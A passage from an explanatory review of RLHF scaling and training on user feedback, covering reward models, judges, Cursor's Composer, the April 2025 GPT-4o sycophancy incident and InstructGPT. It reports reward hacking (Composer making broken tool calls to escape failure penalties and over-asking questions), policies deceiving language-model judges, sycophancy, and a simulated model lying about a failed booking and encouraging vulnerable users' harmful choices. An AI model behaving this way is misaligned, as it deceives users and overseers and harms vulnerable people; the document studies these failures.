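Here Δ*r* is the new reward model's score minus the old one's, and κ depends on the length and settings of the training run. The covariance is taken across the policy's own answers to the same prompt. If the new reward model raises scores most for the answers with the most headings, the policy will write more headings, whether or not they help a reader. Across 54 training runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, this formula explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length after 200 steps. Removing all headings, bold text and list markers from an answer lowered its reward by about half a standard deviation, although the words were otherwise the same. A maths test that marks only the final answer gives no credit for formatting or length.

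The same calculation was also used to predict which edits would most improve quality, as judged by two stronger reward models. Its ranking of the edits was nearly right for the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the true ranking had reversed. A developer who chooses a reward model after a short trial run may therefore choose the wrong one.

Reward can also rise for harmless reasons without improving test scores. Part of the reward measures chat quality, which mathematics and programming tests don't cover. Reward is also averaged over randomly sampled answers, while Hou and colleagues tested each policy with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. If a policy already solves a problem with greedy decoding, training can raise its success rate on random samples from 60% to 90% without changing the test score.

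### More prompts are not more feedback

The 200,000-prompt run is only loosely comparable to pretraining. In the Chinchilla law, each additional token is new text, but the additional prompts in this run brought no new human judgments because the reward model had finished training before the run began. The policy drew on the same stock of feedback throughout, which is closer to training repeatedly on one corpus. Hou and colleagues also ran no pretraining experiments, so they did not measure what the same compute would have achieved there. Their results show that more policy training against a fixed reward model soon stops helping, but they are much weaker evidence about the value of more human feedback.

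More labels for the reward model did help. The team trained reward models on up to 11,000 maths questions and varied the amount of data in two ways. One series used all the questions and increased the labelled solutions per question from 5 to 40. The other kept 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions from an eighth of the total to all of them. The two approaches can produce datasets of the same size, such as 55,000 solutions from either 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each or 1,375 questions with 40 each. Each reward model then picked the best of 4 or 64 answers to new problems.

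For the same total number of solutions, more questions always worked better than more solutions per question. The difference was larger when the reward model had to choose among 64 answers. The fortieth solution to a geometry problem probably repeats a method or mistake from the first ten, while a new question can involve a different theorem and different mistakes. A reward model trained on only a few questions can also memorise their answers, which doesn't help it judge solutions to other questions. Performance rose almost linearly as the team added questions, with no plateau up to 11,000. But the labels only marked solutions as right or wrong, so the study did not test whether varied prompts matter as much for comparisons of essays or advice.

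Hou and colleagues also tried labelling each step of a maths solution by checking how often the model reached the right answer when it continued from that step. The resulting reward models chose better answers to MATH problems, but did not do so consistently on science or programming questions, for which the team had no step labels. The team therefore did not use these reward models to train policies.

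### Six million prompts at ByteDance

A few months later, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance published the most detailed reply, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Their smaller policy, with about 25 billion parameters, had the same average test score, 37.7, with an initial one million prompts and with five million more added. In the six-million-prompt run, the score peaked at around step 3,500 and then fell. This agrees with the earlier finding that extra prompts alone don't help, and the team went on to investigate why.

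Tasks where a program could check the answer, such as coding, used verifiable rewards. Other tasks used a generative reward model, a language model that compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and scores it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. For maths and logic problems, the reference was a known correct solution. For tasks like creative writing, the SFT model generated several answers and an ordinary reward model selected the best one as the reference.

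The policy's answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. This was suspicious because it implied that the policy was beating correct solutions and hand-picked answers nearly every time. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, many were worse than the references and contained patterns that raised the score without improving the answer. This problem was more common and more serious at higher scores.

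Their remedy, Pre-PPO, keeps only the prompts with the lowest scores. After adjusting for differences between subjects, they added the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts (roughly half a million) to the original million. The policy still had something to learn from these prompts and had not found an easy way to exploit the reward on them. Adding the lowest 20% or 50% instead made the results worse, so most of the five million prompts were harmful or useless with this reward.

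They also changed the order of training, starting with code, where the checks were most reliable, then adding maths and finally everything else. Together, the two changes raised the smaller policy's average from 37.7 to 38.8. A policy of about 150 billion parameters improved from 49.7 to 50.8, and from 34.0 to 35.4 on a harder set of tests. Most of that last gain came from selecting prompts, which alone brought the score to 35.1. Human evaluators gave the larger policy 67.6 with the new method and 64.4 with the old one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Their scores for creative writing rose by 2.5 points, but the evidence for that gain was weaker.

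These gains are small, but they came from fewer prompts than the failed run used. They were also as large for the 150-billion-parameter policy as for the smaller one. This is consistent with the earlier result about large policies, because Shen and colleagues measured improvement over standard RLHF, not over the SFT model.

The three types of reward remained useful for different lengths of time:

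| Source of the reward | Typical tasks | When test scores stopped improving |
|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the answer | Code | Still improving at the end of training |
| Generative reward model with a correct solution | Maths, logic | About step 2,800 |
| Generative reward model with a chosen SFT answer | Creative writing, role play | About step 2,100 |

A reward tied to a correct solution therefore remained useful about a third longer than one that wasn't, and checks run by a program remained useful longest. But the tasks also differed, and code may have offered more room for improvement than creative writing, whatever the source of the reward. A cleaner experiment would use all three rewards on the same problems.

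Shen and colleagues found a plausible reason for the difference. They took five answers to each prompt and measured how much editing would turn one into another. Checkers and reward models given correct solutions gave clearly different scores even to nearly identical answers, such as two calculations that differ by one digit. Without a correct solution, the reward model did so only for answers that looked very different. This becomes a bigger problem as training continues, because the policy's answers grow less varied and the remaining differences may eventually be too small for such a reward model to detect.

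RLHF therefore plateaus partly because of limits in the reward. Improving the reward moves the plateau, even with the same policy and algorithm. But the longest-lasting improvements depended on known answers, which most requests for advice or a short story don't have.

### Larger and more thoughtful judges

For tasks without known answers, developers can use a larger reward model. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs, more than half of them labelled by people, and used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest reward model produced the best style-corrected results on Arena Hard. The policy trained with the smallest one raised its score mainly by writing longer answers. The policy trained with the largest also scored about three points higher on AIME 2025.

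Preference data from elsewhere added little. The team tried starting the 72-billion-parameter reward model from WorldPM, a model already trained on 15 million forum votes. This version did better early in training, but after training on all the pairs it scored 94.1% on a standard reward-model test, compared with 95.2% for a version without the forum votes.

In this project, RLHF also lowered scores by 12 to 21 points on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions such as a word limit. An annotator may prefer a fuller answer that breaks the limit. The team then added a round of training in which a program checked whether answers followed the instructions, and the finished models scored well above their level before RLHF.

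*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, NVIDIA's next model in the series, used a reward model that reasons about two answers before judging them. The reward model had 235 billion parameters and was trained partly on human preferences. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the first 100 steps of RLHF raised the policy's score on the difficult prompts in Arena Hard from 71.5 to 81.7, and on creative writing from 40.6 to 68.6. Another 60 steps brought the scores to 80.7 and 71.2. The early gains are much larger than those in the 2024 study, but they level off just as quickly. From the same starting point, the policy reached 85.5 and 71.0 in 52 steps by a different method, in which three specialised versions of the model acted as teachers and scored every token it wrote. One teacher had been trained with RLHF, so this method doesn't replace human feedback, but it shows that the policy could score higher than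 81.7 on the Arena Hard prompts.

Reasoning does not always make a reward model better for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges that reason first with judges that answer immediately. They used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes for Reddit stories as the measure of true quality. The reasoning judges agreed with this model more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched experiments, training with the judges that answered immediately produced better policies. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was also more useful as a reward at 79% accuracy than after further training raised its accuracy to 82%.

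Using a larger judge raised the policy's ratings substantially, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the policy's best Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, from 1488 to 1719. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 79% of comparisons with the policy trained using the smaller judge. Doubling the size of the policy instead gave a similar rating, 1736. But a policy could be rated highly despite a serious loss of variety. In one experiment, 94% of the stories from the best-rated policy began with the same line.

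Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, seemed to find the opposite about reasoning. They used a 120-billion-parameter reasoning model as the measure of true quality. Every policy trained with judges that answered immediately eventually got worse by this measure. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline, but none prevented it. With judges that had learned to imitate the 120-billion-parameter model's reasoning, the policies' scores kept rising through 1,200 steps of training.

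In both studies, the judges that worked best resembled the model that measured quality. Raychev and colleagues measured quality with a model that answers immediately, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured judges that also answer immediately. When they had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained by the immediate judge in 42 pairs, barely more than half.

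The rising scores in the other experiment were also misleading. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the best-scoring policy had learned to deceive language-model judges instead of doing what users asked. It also deceived GPT-4.1, a judge not used in its training. An 8-billion-parameter policy outscored several far more capable models on Arena Hard's creative writing prompts this way. From the scores alone, reasoning judges would have seemed to remove the plateau.

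Some gains hold up when people check them. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes policies that reason before they answer and learn from preference rewards. Human evaluators preferred an 8-billion-parameter policy of this kind to one trained without reasoning and to an ordinary chat model with 70 billion parameters. Reasoning also changed how the policies exploited the reward. Those that answered directly overused bullet lists, while those that reasoned were more likely to add lines designed to keep the user engaged, which are harder to detect.

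## Learning from users after release

The RLHF runs by Hou and colleagues relied on a fixed set of human judgments. A released product can supply new ones continuously, as its users react to the current model's answers while working on tasks that matter to them. But most users never comment on an answer, and an answer that pleases a user may not help them.

### What users' reactions reveal

The percentages below come from two papers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted the reactions to answers from Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT.

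| Signal | Frequency | Noise | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reaction | 0.1% of answers | Most people who like an answer don't react to it | Favours cheerful answers and goodbyes |
| Correction or added detail | 27% of user messages | The user may just want something extra | Misses people who give up |
| Same request repeated | 5% of user messages | Doesn't show what was wrong | Counts a justified refusal as a failure |
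| Code edit kept or deleted | Every edit | People delete good code when their plans change | Misses edits the model avoided making |

Praise is much rarer than correction, at 1.25% of messages. Estimates of how common correction is depend on the definition. Jin and colleagues classed about 36% of messages, excluding opening requests, as corrections or refinements. Peng, Qi and colleagues (*WildReward*, 2026) sorted 10,000 follow-ups from the same collection and found criticism in only 17%. Jin and colleagues' figure is probably higher because it includes people who merely added detail to their request, such as asking for a shorter letter, and who may have been happy with the first response.

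Han and colleagues chose hearts as a training signal partly because users who gave them were more likely to come back. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in the share of thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who enjoy chatting may both react more and return more.

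Users also tend to complain when a model refuses a request, even when it should refuse. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 answers, with labels based on what users wrote next. They had corrected 572 of these labels (0.3%) because a user had complained about a justified refusal. Without those corrections, the share of test cases in which a 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred the refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. A small number of biased reactions can therefore make a reward model much worse if they all concern the same kind of request.

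### Learning from the next message

Users often say what is wrong with an answer in their next message, which they can't do with a rating. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train models directly on these messages, with no reward model and no labels. Language models can often correct an answer after reading a complaint about it, so the method, called self-distillation, trains a model to give the corrected kind of answer from the start.

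In one of their examples, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Here *x* is the conversation up to the answer, *y* is the answer, and *o* is the user's follow-up.

The training program first calculates how probable the model finds each token of its answer, given the conversation. It then inserts the follow-up into the prompt, tells the model to use it as guidance, and calculates the probabilities of the same tokens again. The model doesn't generate any new text. Each token $y_i$ receives a score, called its advantage, which compares the two probabilities:

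$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_{<i}$ denotes the answer tokens before $y_i$. The advantage is positive when the follow-up made the token more probable and negative when it made the token less probable.

In an invented example, the follow-up raises the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.90 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.05. The advantage is then +0.12 for "YES" and −2.48 for the comma. Training slightly raises the probability of "YES" and strongly lowers that of the comma, so the model becomes more likely to end its answer after the first word. A thumbs-down for the whole answer would also have penalized the correct "YES".

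These updates reduce the KL divergence between the model's probabilities without the follow-up and its probabilities with it, averaged over the model's own answers. The probabilities with the follow-up serve as the training target, and the developer recalculates them as training proceeds.

The model must be told to treat the follow-up as guidance. If it only had to guess which answer came before "I said YES or NO only", it would find the full sentence more probable, because that sentence provoked the complaint, and training would then reinforce the mistake. The method therefore works only as well as the model can interpret what users write. When the follow-up is unrelated, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4 after an email draft, the advantages are close to zero and the model hardly changes.

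The team trained four models on WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations in which users gave some kind of feedback. It has about 20,000 conversations, of which 14,000 contain at least one follow-up, and these yielded around 50,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers, so the data were off-policy for all four models.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B (SFT) | Olmo3-7B (DPO) |
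|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
| IFEval | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 80.2 → 80.4 |
| Arena Hard, hard prompts | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Arena Hard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 24.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B improved most on AlpacaEval but got worse on Arena Hard's hard prompts, which cover mathematics and programming. Its score there fell 1.2 points from 9.0, or about 13%. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably. Qwen3-8B improved on every test, which fits that explanation, but two models are not much evidence. Although the follow-ups came from real people, the gains on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard show only that simulated judges preferred the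 new answers.

The selection of conversations also mattered. WildFeedback keeps about 3% of WildChat. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 14,000 randomly drawn conversations instead, it rose to 50.7 on AlpacaEval but fell slightly on hard prompts, from 14.0 to 13.4. Random conversations were still useful, but a developer with millions of conversations would do better to select which ones to train on.

The team also used the same conversations as a fixed corpus, training Qwen3-4B to imitate the assistant's answers with ordinary SFT. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 58.1 to 51.2. Older models had written many of the answers, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The same conversations improved the model when the users' replies determined which parts of each answer to reinforce.

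### How much of the gain comes from users

Jin and colleagues instead had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its answer when a user's follow-up asked for a change, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original. In a second method, meant for requests without a follow-up, the model wrote 64 answers and a reward model ranked them using a summary of the user's past preferences.

They included the controls needed to isolate the users' contribution. In one, the model rewrote its answers without being given the follow-up. In another, the reward model had no information about the user. The first column of results shows how often a language model, prompted to judge as the user would, chose the new answer over ChatGPT's original one.

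| Training | Judged as the user would | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the follow-up | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without the user summary | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with the user summary | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting without the users' follow-up, which added 13.8 points in the first column. Including the follow-up added another 5.7 points there, but only half a point on AlpacaEval, where no particular user is involved. Knowledge of individual users mainly helped the model suit those users. In a human study, ten people preferred the trained models to the starting model in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons, but they did not judge the controls.

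The method also depended on ordinary preference data. A reward model discarded rewrites that scored below the original answer, along with low-quality examples. Training on rewrites gained 23.4 points in the user-based evaluation with this filtering, but only 2.5 points without it, partly because some users gave harmful feedback or contradicted their earlier requests.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to solve this problem by splitting each follow-up into parts. Suppose a user asks for a short explanation of a scientific idea and gets one that is too long and contains an error. The user then points out both faults, asks for an analogy with cooking, and requests a poem about something else. Any good answer to the original question would have been short and correct, so those complaints should change the model's default behaviour. The cooking analogy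 suits this user but would be odd in most explanations. The request for a poem is unrelated to the quality of the first answer.

The method trains one small add-on to the model on general corrections and another on optional refinements. The second add-on takes each finished answer and either applies one of those refinements or, for most requests, leaves the answer unchanged. In real user feedback, about 19% of the parts were general corrections, 43% were optional refinements, and 38% gave no usable direction.

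After training on 15,000 examples of real feedback, a 14-billion-parameter model gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and lost 0.1 on MMLU-Pro. When the researchers used the same add-on for corrections and refinements, the IFEval and AlpacaEval scores were about two points lower. The gains are modest, but they support the idea that a model should not treat one person's request as a default for all users.

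Li and colleagues also compared real feedback with feedback simulated by a language model. The first feedback on a task was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on in 97.0% of simulated cases but only 50.4% of real ones. When they matched the kinds of task, the figures were 96.7% and 54.0%. Experiments with simulated users are therefore likely to overstate how quickly a model can learn from real ones. For example, self-distillation let Qwen3-4B satisfy a simulated user's preference for casual, concise answers after about 50 exchanges, but real users would rarely express such a preference so consistently.

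Still, noisy user reactions can produce a competitive reward model. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model entirely on users' follow-ups, then used it to score Llama 3.1 8B's answers during training. Llama's Arena Hard score rose from 55.7 to 63.5, compared with 57.7 with a conventional reward model. A language model had converted the follow-ups into labels, so this result, too, relied on more than the users.

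### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions while they work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system. Composer had already learned mainly in simulated programming environments. These reproduce a computer well, but the person who reads the code and decides what to do next is much harder to simulate.

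Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor's software turns users' responses into rewards, and the training program updates all of the model's weights. The company then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Even then, the rewards are so noisy that each update needs a very large batch.

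In an A/B test, where the company randomly assigns users to different versions of the model, the trained version of Composer 1.5 did better on three measures:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The first measure is more convincing than a rating, because a programmer who keeps an edit has to work with it afterward. But the company did not publish the rates before training or the margins of error. It also did not compare the new version with one given the same amount of extra training in simulation, so the specific benefit of training with real users remains uncertain.

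Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to produce a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty for failing. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. A task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, whereas a discarded example counts as zero. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls in the training data as failures.

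The second problem was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many. The share of answers with edits began to drop sharply. Cursor's staff noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward function until the share stabilised.

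Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but a programmer with work to finish will notice that the code is missing. This argument works well for faults that users can see, but it is weaker when they can't judge the result or when they like something that is bad for them.

### When approval departs from benefit

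OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day.

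OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. These ratings probably also increased sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

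A small change in the weight of a reward can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.4 points below a frank one, while users' thumbs ratings score it 1 point above. If the developer adds the thumbs ratings at a weight of 0.3, the frank answer still scores 0.1 points higher overall. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher, and every update on similar prompts then makes flattery more common. These numbers are invented, but they show how several changes that each look harmless could together change behaviour visibly.

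Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which looked good but did not measure sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, in which users liked the new version. These tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they measured much the same approval that the new reward encouraged and could hardly reveal when that approval was misleading. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

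The company then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to try some updates with volunteers first. OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training. That should help with answers that people later regret, but long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure and is harder to trace to a particular answer.

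Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced a more extreme version of this failure in simulation the year before. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs up and down from simulated users, choosing situations in which a harmful answer could earn approval. When the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see, it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When users described a temptation such as taking drugs, it learned to encourage those who wanted encouragement.

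The model learned to give harmful encouragement even when the vulnerable users who rewarded it made up only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy conversations. It learned to recognise them from details of their background and gave everyone else ordinary advice. An average score across all users would barely change as a result, and standard tests often showed no increase in sycophancy or toxicity.

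Two attempts to prevent this only partly worked. Mixing in safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from training helped in some situations, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the error and began to talk people out of booking instead.

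These experiments show what training can produce when some users reward harm, but not how many real users would do so. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. The effect also appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

Han and colleagues later ran a milder test with real people. They trained a model to predict which of Meta AI's answers would receive a heart, then used its predictions, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter policy. Three versions of the policy each answered at least a million prompts from users.

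| Weight of the heart reward | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one, so the policy learned to say goodbye. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight said it repeatedly while the user was still writing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

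Approval and quality clearly diverged here, although a reward model, rather than the users, scored helpfulness. The harm was mostly an irritating personality, nothing like the manipulation in the simulations. But hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be most open to influence. The trial compared averages and broad types of conversation, so it would not reveal harm to a few vulnerable people.

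### Whether the gains continue

The longest published series of updates comes from another Meta product, which lets people create characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the product's model, eight of them developed after the public launch in July 2024. The team compared each new release with its predecessor in a seven-day A/B test. They measured how regularly people used the product (breadth) and how much active users engaged with it (depth).

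Seven of the eight releases increased both measures. The seventh release had the largest gain in breadth, 8.8%, and increased depth by 11.2%. Returns were not obviously shrinking, unlike in the RLHF runs that trained against a fixed reward model. The fifth release failed because of over-optimisation, leaving breadth unchanged and lowering depth by 2.9%. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's answers higher 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. The team now aims for about 60% and treats anything over 65% as a warning.

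User data accounts for only part of these gains, because the product also gained new features during the same period. Introducing image generation alone raised breadth by 1.7%. The main reward came from paid annotators, who compared answers to prompts from real conversations. The team found users' own reactions too noisy for this purpose, even after filtering. It used only two of the user signals it tried, a thumbs up and whether the user continued the conversation, and only to help select examples for SFT.

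Users' most valuable contribution here may have been their prompts. The team trained the same checkpoint separately on conversations with the latest model and on conversations with earlier models. The latest conversations produced 10.6% higher depth and 1.6% higher breadth than the older ones.

Part of each new batch of feedback only keeps the reward model up to date. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in that month's batch but 57.2% of those in October's. Adding the October data brought accuracy on that batch up to 72.1%. By the end of December, after two more batches, accuracy on the newest data was 74.2%, not much higher than in September. On a second type of data, in which annotators chatted with the model themselves, accuracy improved more, from 60.8% to 66.9%. So a steady supply of new data doesn't necessarily bring steady improvement,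 because users, characters and the model keep changing.

Engagement was also the product's measure of success, and people can spend more time with a chatbot without being better off. Meanwhile, the model became worse at maths and programming. Shortly before the public launch, it scored 50.5% on MATH, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from, and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 86.0%. But some behaviour improved in ways most users would want. The share of answers that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over seven versions.

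Adding more users seems to help more than collecting additional messages from the same users. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of equal size and always got better results from the one that drew on ten times as many people. Jin and colleagues found the same when they compared 1,268 users with 10. This may be partly because users want different things. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, about half preferred full answers and 36% preferred concise ones. A company with a popular product therefore has an advantage that is hard to match with a small team of annotators.

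But weak signals remain a problem even with many users. If 0.1% of answers receive hearts, a million answers bring about 1,000 hearts. In the trial by Han and colleagues, with a million prompts for each version, the 9.7% increase was only just distinguishable from chance (*p* = 0.034). Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample, so an increase half as large would need four times as much traffic to detect with the same confidence.

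No published study measures how quality grows as a product's feedback increases from, say, a million reactions to a billion. Peng and colleagues' reward model generally improved with more data, but the whole dataset had only 186,000 examples. Li and colleagues found further gains in a second round of training, using simulated feedback. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that a model kept improving over repeated rounds of learning from its own experience, but that experience came from two simple text games.

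Current evidence favours using real conversations to learn what people ask for and where the model fails, then having trained annotators or automatic checks judge the answers. Users' judgments are most reliable when users have to act on the answer, as programmers do when they keep an edit, and least reliable in conversations about feelings or personal decisions, where a pleasing answer may not be a good one and the user may not find out for months.

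Those personal conversations are also the most sensitive to store. Nie and colleagues screened conversations for identifying details before annotators or training programs could use them. Screening isn't enough for methods that adapt to individuals, because a summary of someone's preferences is useful only if the developer keeps it linked to that person. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent, and warn that people could use repeated feedback to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. A developer can't simply share the data with outsiders to check for such problems, because the conversations that would reveal them are private.

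## Whether feedback adds skill or selects among existing skills

In 2022, annotators preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which suggested that a little feedback improved a model more than a large increase in size did. The smaller model also drew on what it had learned in pretraining, so the result does not show whether feedback gave it new abilities or only led it to use the ones it already had.

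### A small model that people preferred

Feedback took very little of the compute. Ouyang and colleagues give these figures for the 175-billion-parameter version, in petaflop/s-days (about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs each):

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

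About 57% of the prompts were requests for open-ended writing or ideas, and only about 18% involved classification or answering questions. One prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more story assignments, as a web page plausibly might. InstructGPT wrote the story, which an annotator would choose regardless of what else the two models knew.

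Standard tests are a better measure of the models' knowledge. For the scores below, each prompt began with a few solved examples, so a model could infer the task without training on human feedback.

| Test | GPT-3 1.3B | InstructGPT 1.3B | GPT-3 175B | 175B after RL alone | InstructGPT 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
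| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The small InstructGPT scored about as well as the small GPT-3 on the first three tests, which covered reading and arithmetic, and worse on French translation. People preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but it scored far below that model on all four tests.

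Reinforcement learning alone lowered the large model's scores by almost 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation. The team prevented most of this loss by alternating updates on rewards with updates on GPT-3's pretraining text, using eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not restore the 1.3-billion-parameter model's SQuAD and DROP scores, even when the penalty was a hundred times its usual strength and held the policy close to the original GPT-3.

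Other results suggest that GPT-3 already had many of the abilities that people liked in InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the large InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt began with examples of following instructions, which didn't change its parameters. InstructGPT could also answer questions about code, although code made up a tiny part of its feedback data. GPT-3 answered one such question correctly in about half its attempts.

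Unwanted abilities also remained after feedback training. The large InstructGPT had a lower toxicity score than GPT-3 when prompted for respectful language (0.196 against 0.233), but a higher one when prompted for offensive language (0.400 against 0.285). Feedback had made it better at following either instruction.

The preference labels could hardly have carried much factual knowledge. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so one ranking conveys at most 18.5 bits. Even if all 33,000 prompts had come with nine answers, the rankings would have conveyed at most 76 kilobytes, the size of about 13,000 words of plain text. That is enough to indicate what kind of answer people like, but not to teach a subject such as chemistry. Skills, however, can improve through practice with very little outside information. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned to play Go from the results of its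 own games.

### A thousand examples

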